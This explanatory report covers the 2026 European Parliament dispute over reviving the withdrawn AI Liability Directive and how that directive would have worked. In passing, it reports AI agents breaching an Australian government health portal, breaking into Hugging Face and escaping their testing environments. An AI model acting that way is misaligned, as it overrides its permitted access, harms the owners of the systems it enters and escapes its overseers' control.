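# The dispute over AI liability rules among the European Parliament's centrist groups

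## What is liability for AI, and who makes EU law on it?

In a debate on global rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) disagreed over whether the EU needs a new law to make AI companies pay for harm their systems cause. Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that Socialist and Green members called for such a law while the centre-right argued for less regulation, splitting the parties that support Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Much of the argument concerned the AI Liability Directive, a bill that the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

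### What a claimant has to prove

Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate others for damage one has caused them. Suppose a supermarket employee mops the floor and leaves it wet without a warning sign. A customer slips, breaks her wrist and loses a month's wages. If the supermarket refuses to pay, she can sue, and she will usually have to prove four things. First, the supermarket owed her a duty of care, here a duty to keep its floors reasonably safe. Second, it breached that duty, because a careful shopkeeper would have dried the floor or put up a sign. Third, she suffered damage, which her hospital bill and payslips will show. Fourth, the breach caused the damage, because she slipped on the water and would not have fallen anyway in the shoes she was wearing. National laws in the EU divide up these elements differently, but a claimant in any member state faces similar requirements.

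The customer also has the burden of proof, which means she loses if the judge has heard all the evidence and still cannot tell whether the floor was wet. This rule does little harm to a claimant with three witnesses, but it can defeat a claim when the other side holds the evidence. Here, the supermarket has the cleaning log and the camera footage.

Lawmakers commonly help such a claimant in two ways. They can let the court order disclosure of evidence, so the supermarket must hand over the footage. They can also write a rebuttable presumption into the law, so the court takes a certain fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it. The AI Liability Directive would have done both, according to the European Parliament's file on the proposal, *AI liability directive*.

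The customer's claim over the wet floor depends on fault, so a supermarket that took every reasonable precaution owes her nothing. Strict liability removes that condition. If the same customer buys a kettle and the handle comes off and scalds her hand, EU product liability law lets her claim from the manufacturer without showing that anyone at the factory was careless. She still has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect injured her. The manufacturer has some defences, but a clean inspection record is not in itself one of them. The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, and a new Product Liability Directive extends it to software, for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

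Compensation is also different from a fine. If a safety inspector fined the supermarket over its wet floor, the money would go to the state, not to the customer. To get compensation, she would have to bring her own claim, which she could do even if the inspector had found nothing wrong.

This distinction matters in the AI dispute because the EU's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, sets safety and transparency duties and punishes breaches with fines. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who was one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, argues that it is not a general liability regime, because fines can punish a company and leave its victims with nothing (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). CEPA, a think tank that wants new liability rules, says in *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* that the Act concentrates on safe design, but that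 a safely developed system can still cause harm once people use it.

### Why AI makes proof harder

Now suppose the supermarket replaces the mop with a cleaning robot steered by an AI model. One night the robot leaves a puddle in the dairy aisle, and the first customer of the morning slips and breaks her wrist. She can prove damage as easily as before, but breach and causation are harder to prove.

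One difficulty is opacity. The robot's behaviour comes from a model that its developers trained on large amounts of data, and the trained model consists of numbers, often billions of them. A lawyer can ask an employee why he went home without drying the floor, but nobody can find the reason the robot left that aisle wet by reading those numbers. Another difficulty is secrecy, because the test results, logs and training data belong to companies and the customer has no right to browse through them. Disclosure of evidence deals with the secrecy but does much less about the opacity, since the developer may hand over everything it has and still be unable to explain what happened.

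The robot's mistake may also be one that nobody programmed. In conventional software, an expert can sometimes find the faulty instruction and the person who wrote it, but a trained model may have no such instruction. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, before today's chatbots and agents, the European Parliament pointed out that ordinary liability rules are weak where robots learn from their own experience and act in ways nobody could foresee, according to an article published by the legal directory Chambers.

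Fault usually depends on whether the danger was foreseeable, because a careful company guards against the dangers it can anticipate. If the robot's maker can show that it tested the machine thoroughly and that no test produced a puddle, the customer may be able to prove that the robot caused her fall but not that anybody was at fault.

Even if she finds a fault, such as the maker skipping a round of testing on tiled floors, she must also show that it caused her fall. She would have to persuade a judge that the missing tests would have revealed the problem, that the maker would have fixed it and that the fixed robot would have dried the aisle. According to Soares, Benifei and other critics of the present law say that fault and causation remain hard to prove when AI systems make decisions autonomously. They are referring to this difficulty of linking a company's carelessness to a particular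 act of its system.

The number of companies involved also makes it harder to bring a claim. One firm develops a general-purpose model. Another, which the AI Act calls the provider, builds the model into a robot and sells it. The supermarket, which the Act calls the deployer, uses the robot. Each can plausibly blame the others. The developer can say that the provider adapted the model badly, the provider that the supermarket ignored the manual, and the supermarket that it simply switched on a certified machine. The customer must either work out whose breach it was before suing, or sue all of them and pay for a longer trial. Benifei raised the problem of assigning responsibility along this chain in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a few days before the October debate.

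The chain also matters for the companies in it, especially small ones. A corner shop that rents a cleaning robot knows far less about the model than the developer does, but the shop is the easiest defendant for an injured customer to find. CEPA argues that small businesses and citizens who adopt AI now bear most of the risk, and that the firms creating the technology should bear it instead.

Unlike a broken wrist, the harm from many of the uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit, can go unnoticed by the victim. An applicant whom a program wrongly rejects gets the same email as other rejected applicants. She may not know that software made the choice, and she cannot see how it ranked the other candidates, which she would need to know to recognize the mistake.

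Courts have long decided cases about medicines and aircraft, where the evidence is technical, the defendant holds most of it and several firms helped make the product. So AI probably makes an old problem worse, and the dispute is partly about how much worse. Courts rely on expert witnesses in such cases, but experts are expensive, and for a claimant with a broken wrist and a month's lost wages, proving her case may cost more than she could win.

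She would rely mostly on national rules. Each country's own law governs liability for AI, though EU directives shape some of it, as Chambers describes. A court applying traditional rules would have to work out cause and responsibility case by case. The same puddle could therefore lead to a payment in one member state and nothing in another. Only an EU law could give claimants in all 27 the same help with proof.

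### How the EU makes a law

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission has one member from each EU country and, with few exceptions, only it can propose laws. The European Parliament has 720 directly elected members, and the Council is made up of ministers from the national governments. Most laws, including liability rules, pass only if Parliament and the Council approve the same text.

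In Parliament, a proposal goes first to a committee, which appoints one MEP as rapporteur to lead the work and draft amendments. Other committees may add opinions, and then all members vote in plenary session. In the Council, national officials review the text in a working party before ministers decide. Ministers normally need a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from both institutions then settle their differences, with the Commission present.

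The Commission can amend or withdraw its proposal as long as the Council has not acted on it. It formally withdrew the AI Liability Directive in October 2025, before either Parliament or the Council had adopted a position. By then, the directive had a rapporteur, the German MEP Axel Voss, and a Council working party had held preliminary discussions.

The MEPs who want the directive back cannot reintroduce it themselves, but they can ask the Commission to do so. If a majority of all members, at present 361, votes for a formal request, the Commission must either make a proposal or explain why it will not. Parliament has used this route on AI liability before. In 2020 it adopted a resolution, drafted by Voss, that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament. The Commission responded two years later with the more modest directive, which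 would have left liability dependent on fault but made fault-based claims easier to prove.

The Commission's choice between proposing a directive and a regulation also matters. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly and in the same words in every member state. A directive sets a result that every member state must reach, but leaves each national parliament to write the rules into its own law by a deadline, a step called transposition. The deadline for the new Product Liability Directive is 9 December 2026.

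Liability law is an obvious candidate for a directive, because it is part of national civil codes that differ in their basic concepts. But a directive leaves 27 parliaments to write their own laws, and some supporters of AI liability rules thought those laws would vary too much. A study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee recommended in September 2024 that the EU drop the AI directive in favour of a regulation on liability for all software, to keep the market from fragmenting. The Brussels think tank CEPS also favoured a regulation when the Commission announced the directive's withdrawal. Its *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) presented common rules as a source of legal certainty for businesses as well as protection for victims.

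### Von der Leyen's majority, and where the Greens stand

MEPs sit in political groups that cut across nationality. "Von der Leyen's majority" usually means three of them: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), to which she belongs, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, and the liberal group Renew. At the beginning of December 2026, the EPP had 185 seats, the Socialists and Democrats 135 and Renew 78, according to *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)* (Müller, 2026). Together they held 398 of the 720 seats, 37 more than the 361 needed for a majority.

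The three groups' "majority" is looser than readers used to national parliaments might expect, because no coalition contract obliges them to vote together. The Swedish research institute SIEPS examined 5,282 recorded votes from the first two years of the current term and reported in *The Centre Is Holding* (2026) that majorities form issue by issue. It found that the EPP works mainly with the Socialists and Democrats and Renew, and "often" with the Greens.

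That "often" describes the Greens fairly well. The group, which has 53 seats, announced in July 2024 that it would support von der Leyen for a second term, and she won by 401 votes to 284. The ballot was secret, so individual votes were not recorded. The Greens split that November, when Parliament approved her full team of commissioners by 370 votes to 282.

The Greens have not become a regular part of the majority since. EUmatrix's *European Parliament*, an analysis of the chamber's mid-term reshuffle, treats the EPP, Renew and the Socialists and Democrats as the majority. Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026) reports that these three groups were negotiating a coalition for the second half of the term, without the Greens, until Renew and the Socialists and Democrats suspended the talks on 25 November 2026. The split over AI liability inside von der Leyen's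 majority is therefore between the EPP and the Socialists and Democrats. The Greens, an occasional ally of that majority, side with the Socialists and Democrats.

The suspension followed another vote in which the EPP had sided with the far right. Much of the EPP's bargaining power comes from being able to do this, since it could assemble 382 votes with the three groups to its right. According to EUmatrix, it has used right-wing majorities to legislate on the return of irregular migrants and the simplification of companies' sustainability duties. But SIEPS found that these groups are unreliable partners and that most votes still depend on broad compromises.

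The supporters of liability rules have no such alternative. The Socialists and Democrats and the Greens hold 188 seats. If all of Renew and the Left group joined them, they would have 311, 50 short of the number needed for a formal request to the Commission. Most of those 50 would realistically have to come from the EPP. EPP members do not all agree on the subject, and they include Voss, who wrote the 2020 resolution and led the work on the withdrawn directive.

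## What did the groups say in the debate of 22 October 2026?

The debate was about how to strengthen the global governance of AI. *Plenary round-up* (2026), from Parliament's research service (EPRS), lists it under international relations, next to debates on the EU's partnership with the United Kingdom and its coming summit with Canada. This international focus probably explains why Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, spoke for the Commission instead of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The agenda did not mention liability by name, but MEPs brought up the withdrawn directive themselves.

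### Talks with the United States and China

Síkela told the chamber that "artificial intelligence knows no border". He named forums where governments already discuss AI, including the G7, the G20, the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe. He said the EU wanted to work with others on evaluating models, verification and AI security. Soares reports broad support for international cooperation, including with the United States and China. Several speakers compared the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons.

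Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, argued most directly for diplomacy. "We have to start talking to people that we don't agree with," he said, referring to China. He also wanted talks with the United States, whose people he called "sometimes allies".

Most of the forums on Síkela's list would not help with this, because China belongs to the G20 and the United Nations but not to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed extending the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative of 2023 that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. He wanted a binding agreement that would include both the United States and China, and he compared it to past arms control treaties. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, suggested that the EU convene a "Global Forum" with the same two powers.

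The agreement therefore covered the need for talks but little of their content. The technical work on model evaluation that Síkela described is much easier to arrange than a treaty limiting what American and Chinese companies may build.

MEPs do not appear to have voted on what they debated, so the speeches committed nobody to a position. Parliament's own summary, by EPRS, reports votes that week on the Erasmus+ exchange programme, the 2027 budget, critical raw materials and passenger rights, but none on AI governance. A text may still reach the plenary, because earlier in October the Committee on Constitutional Affairs backed a proposal for an international AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation.

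### The Socialist and Green case for a liability law

Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it forward again, according to Stanciuc. His group, the Socialists and Democrats, published more of his reasoning the same day in *S&Ds on AI governance*, which opens with two attacks on computer systems. In June, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) developed by OpenAI breached an Australian government health portal. In October, a cyberattack hit hundreds of French supermarkets, though the group did not say that AI was involved. Agius Saliba argued that anyone who brings a technology to the European market must make it safe, and that a handful of large companies cannot be left to "police themselves".

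Liability fits this argument fairly well, because a developer may decide for itself how much testing is enough, but if somebody gets hurt, a court can disagree and make the developer pay. But Agius Saliba did not explain which victims the directive would have helped. The Australian breach is a poor example, since an EU directive on national liability rules would hardly have governed a claim by the Australian government over damage in Australia. An Italian hospital or a Dutch job applicant suing at home would have been a better example.

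His group also said that it would oppose reopening the AI Act or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It could still want the directive back, because that would have been a separate law. But the Socialists and Democrats are not asking for a compensation chapter inside the AI Act, which would expose the rest of the Act to amendment. They have some reason for caution. The day before the debate, the Council had agreed its position on a package of changes to the EU's digital rules, and Agius Saliba criticised proposals to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

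Most of the coverage quoted an argument by Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. She said people call it "dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable, and asked why Silicon Valley should "get away with it". She blamed big AI companies that were reckless in pursuit of profit, not the technology.

The comparison supports a different law from the one Agius Saliba wanted back. The maker of an exploding charger is strictly liable, whereas claims under the AI Liability Directive would still have depended on fault. If AI companies should answer for harm exactly as charger makers do, the obvious instrument is product liability law, and the new Product Liability Directive was due to cover software from December, seven weeks after she spoke. A Green who thinks that directive too narrow can still use the charger to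 explain the principle, but it is a weaker argument for reviving the withdrawn text.

Van Sparrentak asked for more than a revival. She wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI, Stanciuc reports. The charger comparison does not support this demand, because a charger that blows up in the laboratory does not usually endanger customers. But AI agents have caused damage outside the companies that were testing them, which does support it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated a similar idea, but only for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

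She also told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Donald Trump. The suspicion is understandable, because the Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office. But the timing doesn't show that he was the cause, and the Commission has given other reasons.

Another German Green, Alexandra Geese, was more concerned about leaving the rules to AI companies. Technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", she said, referring to a post by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that had warned about the risks of advanced AI. Von der Leyen had taken up the theme in her State of the Union speech in September, saying that the EU would convene AI laboratories and discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). Geese cited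 former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had warned that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight. If those employees are right, a company may sincerely favour caution and still cut corners when a competitor is about to release a model. That is a reason for binding rules, of which liability is only one kind.

### Kokalari's objection and Lagodinsky's reply

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, said that the Greens and Socialists seemed to live on a "different planet" when they called for more regulation. She argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers were falling behind their American and Chinese competitors.

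One weakness in her first reason is that it relies partly on AI Act rules that do not yet apply. Kokalari herself helped to delay those rules when she led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed some of the Act's central duties. Another weakness, which Benifei had pointed out, is that the Act's fines do not compensate anyone.

Virkkunen gave MEPs a better version of this point in April 2025, when she said that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing anything new (Euronews, 2025). On this view, nobody can tell how much harm will be left to compensate until companies have followed the safety rules for a while. This is a sensible argument for waiting, but each postponement of the Act also delays the evidence, and people harmed by AI in the meantime have to rely on existing law. The argument is also weaker for harm that the Act was never meant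 to prevent.

Kokalari linked her second reason to the formal subject of the debate. If Europe wants to shape the global rules of AI, she said, "we must also lead in developing AI". She seems to mean that a region without leading AI companies has little to offer in negotiations. Agius Saliba, by contrast, said the EU had already led the world on AI governance by legislating, through the AI Act and the GDPR.

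Both arguments have some merit. American companies that want European customers have to follow European rules, whether or not Europe has a leading AI laboratory of its own. But those rules reach only companies that do business in Europe, and the treaty Lagodinsky wanted would also have to bind companies and governments elsewhere. Kokalari's argument is stronger against the treaty than against liability rules, which would apply only to claims in Europe and would not need China's agreement.

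Lagodinsky replied to her that recent reports of AI agents escaping their testing environments, and AI's growing skill at hacking, were reasons to strengthen safeguards. This addressed her complaint about regulation in general but did not really answer her complaint about competitiveness. It also left open whether the safeguards should include a right to compensation.

Lagodinsky had addressed competitiveness in an April 2025 article, *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*. He agreed that Europe should cut red tape, a need he said came up whenever he talked to businesses. He noted that supporters of the withdrawal believed additional liability rules could stifle innovation and investment, but argued that scrapping the directive would bring about what the Commission was trying to avoid. So at least one of the people Kokalari placed on another planet shares her aim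 of competitiveness but disagrees about how a liability law would affect it.

### Síkela's defence of the withdrawal

Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that nobody expected Parliament and the Council to agree soon. He also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which, in Soares's paraphrase, already cover certain aspects of liability.

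The commissioner's claim is more modest than Kokalari's claim of a full rulebook. It leaves room for gaps, and his statement that the Commission had wanted more suggests that he did not think the existing law was complete. His explanation matches the Commission's work programme of February 2025, which gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the ground for withdrawal. Virkkunen gave MEPs a somewhat different reason two months later. According to Euronews, she said she preferred regulations because member states implement directives in different ways.

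The difference matters for any new proposal. The Commission could propose a regulation if the problem was the form of the law, but changing the form might achieve little if the problem was the national governments. In that case, Agius Saliba was urging the wrong institution, or only one of the right ones.

### Voss, and the silence from Renew

Axel Voss, from the same group as Kokalari, gave a quite different speech. Soares reports that Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The regime would require developers to test AI systems before putting them on the market, report incidents, and meet liability requirements.

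Nuclear law offers a precedent for this combination. Alongside the inspections, separate treaties make the operators of nuclear plants liable for accidents without proof of fault. Voss wanted something similar for the operators of high-risk AI when he drafted Parliament's 2020 resolution. His remarks in October 2026 were about an international system, so they did not amount to a request that the Commission restore its directive. However, he clearly did not oppose that directive. When the Commission announced its withdrawal, he told Euronews (2025) that this meant a "Wild West approach to AI liability".

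Renew's position is less clear. Neither Soares nor Stanciuc reports a Renew member speaking on liability, and McNamara, the only Renew member in Soares's account, spoke about diplomacy. Earlier evidence is mixed. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that, at a debate in early 2025, a Liberal MEP called the directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic" and said that stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover. The Social Democrats, the radical left and Voss supported the proposal in that debate.

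Less than three weeks after the Strasbourg debate, Renew Europe held a seminar on who is responsible when chatbots harm children. The group's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) reported that the seminar had exposed gaps in the EU laws that protect children online. This does not commit Renew to supporting a liability law, since the group could want to fill those gaps with safety duties and fines. But it suggests that Renew as a whole has not settled on the view that its member expressed in 2025.

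### Did von der Leyen's allies clash?

The Next Web gave Stanciuc's article, which draws on a report by Pieter Haeck for Politico, two headlines. The one in which EU lawmakers "split" over bringing back AI liability rules is a better description than the one in which von der Leyen's centrist allies "clash" over them.

Agius Saliba and Kokalari belong to the two largest groups in von der Leyen's majority, and they plainly disagreed about whether Europe needs more regulation. But three of the speakers who argued for stricter rules, including the one with the phone charger, were Greens, who are only occasional allies of that majority. The article sums up the centre-right view as the AI Act being enough. That was Kokalari's position, and Voss's speech makes it difficult to attribute it to the whole centre-right. Agence Europe's account of the earlier debate shows that the disagreement was well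 over a year old.

The same groups have also voted together on AI. In March 2026 Parliament adopted its position on the AI omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Kokalari and McNamara led the work. The Socialists and Democrats have three times as many seats as there were votes against, so the group cannot have opposed the text as a bloc, even though it now says it fought "deregulation disguised as simplification" in the omnibus. Two months later the EPP, the Socialists and Democrats, Renew and the Left all called for a new European strategy to deal with dependence on foreign AI models, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026).

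## How would the withdrawn AI Liability Directive have worked?

The directive that Agius Saliba wanted back would have helped victims prove their case when they sued under their own country's law on fault. The Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022 as COM(2022) 496. It would not have given anyone a new right to compensation. In one of the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, the Commission wrote that the directive "does not create new liability claims".

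Article 3 covered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and Article 4 would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission wanted victims of AI to have the same protection as victims of other technologies, and it chose rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool". It decided against reversing the whole burden of proof because it feared that this would discourage companies from developing and using AI. It left strict liability to a review five years after the transposition deadline.

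### A rejected job applicant without the directive

The Commission used recruitment software, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, to illustrate the proposal in a launch text that EUbusiness published. Suppose a 54-year-old accountant applies for a job at a logistics company and meets every requirement in the advertisement. The company uses software that scores each CV out of 100 and automatically rejects anyone below 60. She applies on a Sunday night and receives a rejection email eleven minutes later. Two younger former colleagues with similar CVs get interviews, and she suspects that the software marks down older applicants.

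She could sue the logistics company (the software's deployer) or the firm that developed it (the provider). EU law on discrimination at work already helps her against the logistics company, because if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. But a Sunday email and two colleagues' interviews may not be enough, and the two companies hold the better evidence, such as the average scores of older and younger applicants.

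Her claim against the software firm is harder, because EU discrimination law mainly binds employers. She would probably have to sue under her country's general law on fault and prove that the firm was careless, that its carelessness lowered her score, and that the low score caused her a loss. She could not avoid this by using the new Product Liability Directive, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, according to the European Commission's *Commission services analysis of the links* (2024).

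She can find out a little on her own. The AI Act gives her a right to ask the employer what part the software played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. But according to the European Commission's *Commission services considerations on possible substantive amendments* (2024), this right does not cover the data the software had about her or how it used that data to score her. The GDPR lets her request her own data and some information about the logic of an automated decision, but gives her no general right to the firm's training records or other people's scores.

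Whether a court would order the companies to hand over these records depends on where she lives. National governments described their rules in the Council of the EU's *Comments from Member States* (2024). A French judge can order someone to produce evidence before any lawsuit begins, if the applicant has a legitimate reason. In Lithuania she could ask for disclosure only after suing. Austria generally does not allow people to collect evidence in advance, and Czechia allows disclosure before a lawsuit only in claims over breaches of competition law. So in Vilnius or Vienna she would have to sue before seeing the records. She would normally pay the costs if they contained nothing useful, so a lawyer might well advise her not to sue.

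### How Article 3 would have helped her get evidence

Under the directive, she would first have written to the two companies to ask for the relevant evidence. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order them to disclose it, even before she sued anyone. She would have had to present enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. The job advertisement, her CV, the time of the email and her colleagues' interviews might have been enough, but the proposal did not define plausibility further. Italy thought the threshold was too low for its own legal system and warned that it could encourage unfounded claims.

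A court could have ordered disclosure from the provider, a company that had taken over the provider's duties (for example by selling the software under its own name), or the deployer. A claimant who had sued one of them could have obtained evidence from another only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. Disclosure would have covered only high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires companies to keep detailed records about those. The Commission did not want to make developers of less risky software keep similarly detailed records.

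The judge would have limited the order to what was necessary and proportionate. In the accountant's case, it might have covered the log of her application, the test results for different age groups and the instructions that came with the software, but probably not the whole training dataset. If the software firm objected that its test results were trade secrets, the judge would have had to weigh its interest in secrecy against the accountant's need for the evidence. The judge could have ordered disclosure but let only a few people see the documents, attend the hearing or read the transcript. The firm could also have challenged the order.

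If a claimant sued a firm and the firm disobeyed a court order to disclose test results, the court would have had to presume that the firm had breached the duty the results were meant to show it had breached, such as the AI Act's duty to use suitable training data. The firm could still have rebutted that presumption, but it would have gained little by hiding a bad test result.

Austria pointed out a gap in this penalty. The court could have applied the presumption only when a defendant disobeyed an order made during a lawsuit for damages. If the software firm defied an order made before the lawsuit, the accountant would apparently have had to sue, obtain another order and wait for the firm to defy that one too. National courts could have used their ordinary enforcement powers in the meantime, but the Commission had introduced the presumption because enforcement takes time and money.

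### What Article 4 would have presumed

Suppose the firm does disclose its records, and they show that it trained the software on ten years of hiring decisions in which hardly any successful applicant was over 50, and that it never checked whether age affected the scores. The accountant now has good evidence of fault, but she cannot show that the training data lowered her own score, because she would have to explain how the model processed her CV.

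Article 4 dealt with this step. The court would have presumed that the firm's fault led to her score if she met three conditions:

- She had to prove the fault, unless the court had already presumed it under Article 3. The firm must have breached a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The AI Act's rules on training data require providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, so a breach of them should qualify. Failing to register the software with an authority would not.
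- It had to be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the score. Training data with few successful older applicants would probably satisfy this condition.
- She had to prove that the score gave rise to her damage. This is fairly easy here, because the software rejected everyone below 60.

The firm could then have tried to rebut the presumption, for example by running her CV through the software again with later dates, so that she appeared to be 30. If she still scored 48, perhaps because she had never used the accounting package the job required, the firm would have had a strong defence. The firm can run this test much more easily than she can, which is a good reason to make it responsible for disproving the link.

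She would still have had to show what she lost by being rejected. If 200 people applied, the logistics company might have hired someone else anyway. Whether she could claim for a lost chance, for the insult of discrimination or only for the wages she would otherwise have earned would have depended on national law. Some countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and the directive would not have changed that.

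The conditions also depended on the defendant and the system:

| Defendant | Faults that could trigger the presumption | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Breach of AI Act duties on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action | No presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
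| Deployer of a high-risk system | Ignoring the instructions, failing to monitor or suspend the system, using irrelevant input data, or breaching another relevant duty of care | The same |
| Anyone responsible for another AI system | Breach of a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage | Presumption only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link |
| Private individual using AI outside work | Breach of a relevant duty of care | Presumption only if the person materially interfered with how the system ran, or failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so |

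The logistics company, rather than the software firm, might have been at fault if the instructions told it to upload complete CVs but its staff cut each one to the last five years, erasing most of the accountant's experience. The European Commission gave a similar example, in which a deployer ignores instructions on the quality of data about applicants. For systems that are not high-risk, its example was software that sets car insurance premiums and that a provider has carelessly trained on irrelevant data. A private individual who only switched on a robot lawnmower as intended would not have faced the presumption, but one who let it run where the instructions forbade it might have.

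It is less clear how much Article 4 would have added to her claim against the employer. Czechia asked how the presumption would work where EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof, and whether such claims depend on fault. The EU's Court of Justice has held in sex discrimination cases that an employer's liability cannot depend on fault. If national courts treated her age discrimination claim the same way, it would have fallen outside the directive. The directive would then have helped only her claim against the software firm, although the evidence she obtained for that claim might also have helped her against the employer.

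### The 2024 update

The Commission wrote the proposal before the AI Act was final. According to the European Parliament, discussions on the directive paused until the EU adopted the Act, and resumed when the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024.

The European Commission's *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024) mostly changed terms and cross-references, such as replacing "users" with "deployers". A few changes affected what a claimant could rely on. Input data now had to be "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant, and failure to monitor a system became a separate item in the list of deployers' faults. Austria called the changes minimal.

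Parliament and the Council had added new duties to the Act during the negotiations, including one to assign trained and competent people to oversee high-risk systems. The Commission pointed out that a trained person is more likely to know when to intervene, but took no position on whether to add this duty to Article 4. It therefore left open whether putting an untrained intern in charge of the logistics company's recruitment software should count as a fault that could trigger the presumption.

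### Objections to the design

Belgium objected to basing a liability law on the AI Act's categories. The Act sorts systems by how much harm they might do, which does not determine how hard it is to prove what a system did. A victim of a supposedly low-risk chatbot may face the same opacity as the accountant, but could not have used Article 3 and would have had to persuade the court that proof was excessively difficult. Belgium also complained that the directive did not cover systems that the Act bans. This was only partly right, because in the European Commission's view the presumption applied to AI systems outside the Act's high-risk rules, even though disclosure did not.

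Denmark, by contrast, wanted to limit the whole directive to high-risk systems. It argued that a broad presumption would pressure suppliers of less risky AI to pay for safeguards that the Act did not require of them. This is a real cost, but the presumption would have applied only once a claimant had proved a fault, so a careful supplier would have had less to fear than Denmark suggested.

The Netherlands was worried about who decides whether a system is high-risk. The Act lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk, even if the system is meant for a listed use such as recruitment. A claimant might then have had to dispute that conclusion before she could ask for evidence. This would probably not have stopped the accountant, because the Act always treats a system with a listed use as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring CVs looks like profiling.

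The directive also had a gap for general-purpose models. If the software firm had built its product on another company's language model, the accountant could have used the presumption against that company, but Article 3 would not have let her demand its records. France questioned this omission. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems.

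Several governments thought that claimants would still have had too much to prove. The Netherlands gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have broken. The parents would have had to prove that the software was at fault before they could use a presumption meant to help with claims about software. The Dutch government also feared that Article 4 would increase the burden on claimants in the Netherlands. That seems exaggerated, because Article 1 would have let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants. But the Dutch were right that a list of conditions and exceptions gives a defendant's lawyers many points to dispute.

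The exception for claimants with enough evidence was especially awkward. Austria asked whether a company could escape the presumption just by obeying a disclosure order. The Commission had meant the exception to reward companies for keeping and sharing good records, but even extensive records may not show why a system produced a particular score. France warned that a claimant with access to an expert could lose the presumption even if the expert's findings were inconclusive.

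Perhaps the most serious objection for job applicants was that the directive would not have applied if the software only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that a court could trace the harm to that person in the usual way. This reasoning is much weaker if a recruiter spends ten seconds on each file and follows the score than if she reads the accountant's CV and forms her own view. Belgium, quoting the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, warned that the rule encouraged companies to have people "rubberstamp" the software's output. The GDPR already restricts important decisions made solely by software, which gives employers another reason to have a person sign off, so many rejected applicants might have fallen outside the directive.

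The directive also would not have helped applicants who never suspect discrimination. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, called this an "information gap" that the EU had to address for the directive to meet its aims. The accountant suspected discrimination because two former colleagues talked to her. The AI Act's right to an explanation partly fills this gap, but she has to ask for the explanation, and it would not cover how the software treated other people.

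The directive would have left in place 27 national laws on fault, along with each country's rules on which losses count, how several wrongdoers share liability, how courts calculate damages and how long a victim has to sue. Ziosi and colleagues concluded that the proposal reduced legal fragmentation but not legal uncertainty. The Commission defended this approach by arguing that rules on proof could fit into existing national systems "without friction", whereas a common definition of fault would have meant rewriting basic parts of civil law. Belgium and France replied that Article 4 had introduced a definition anyway, by requiring a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the damage. In Belgium, breaking a legal rule is normally a fault whatever the rule was meant to protect.

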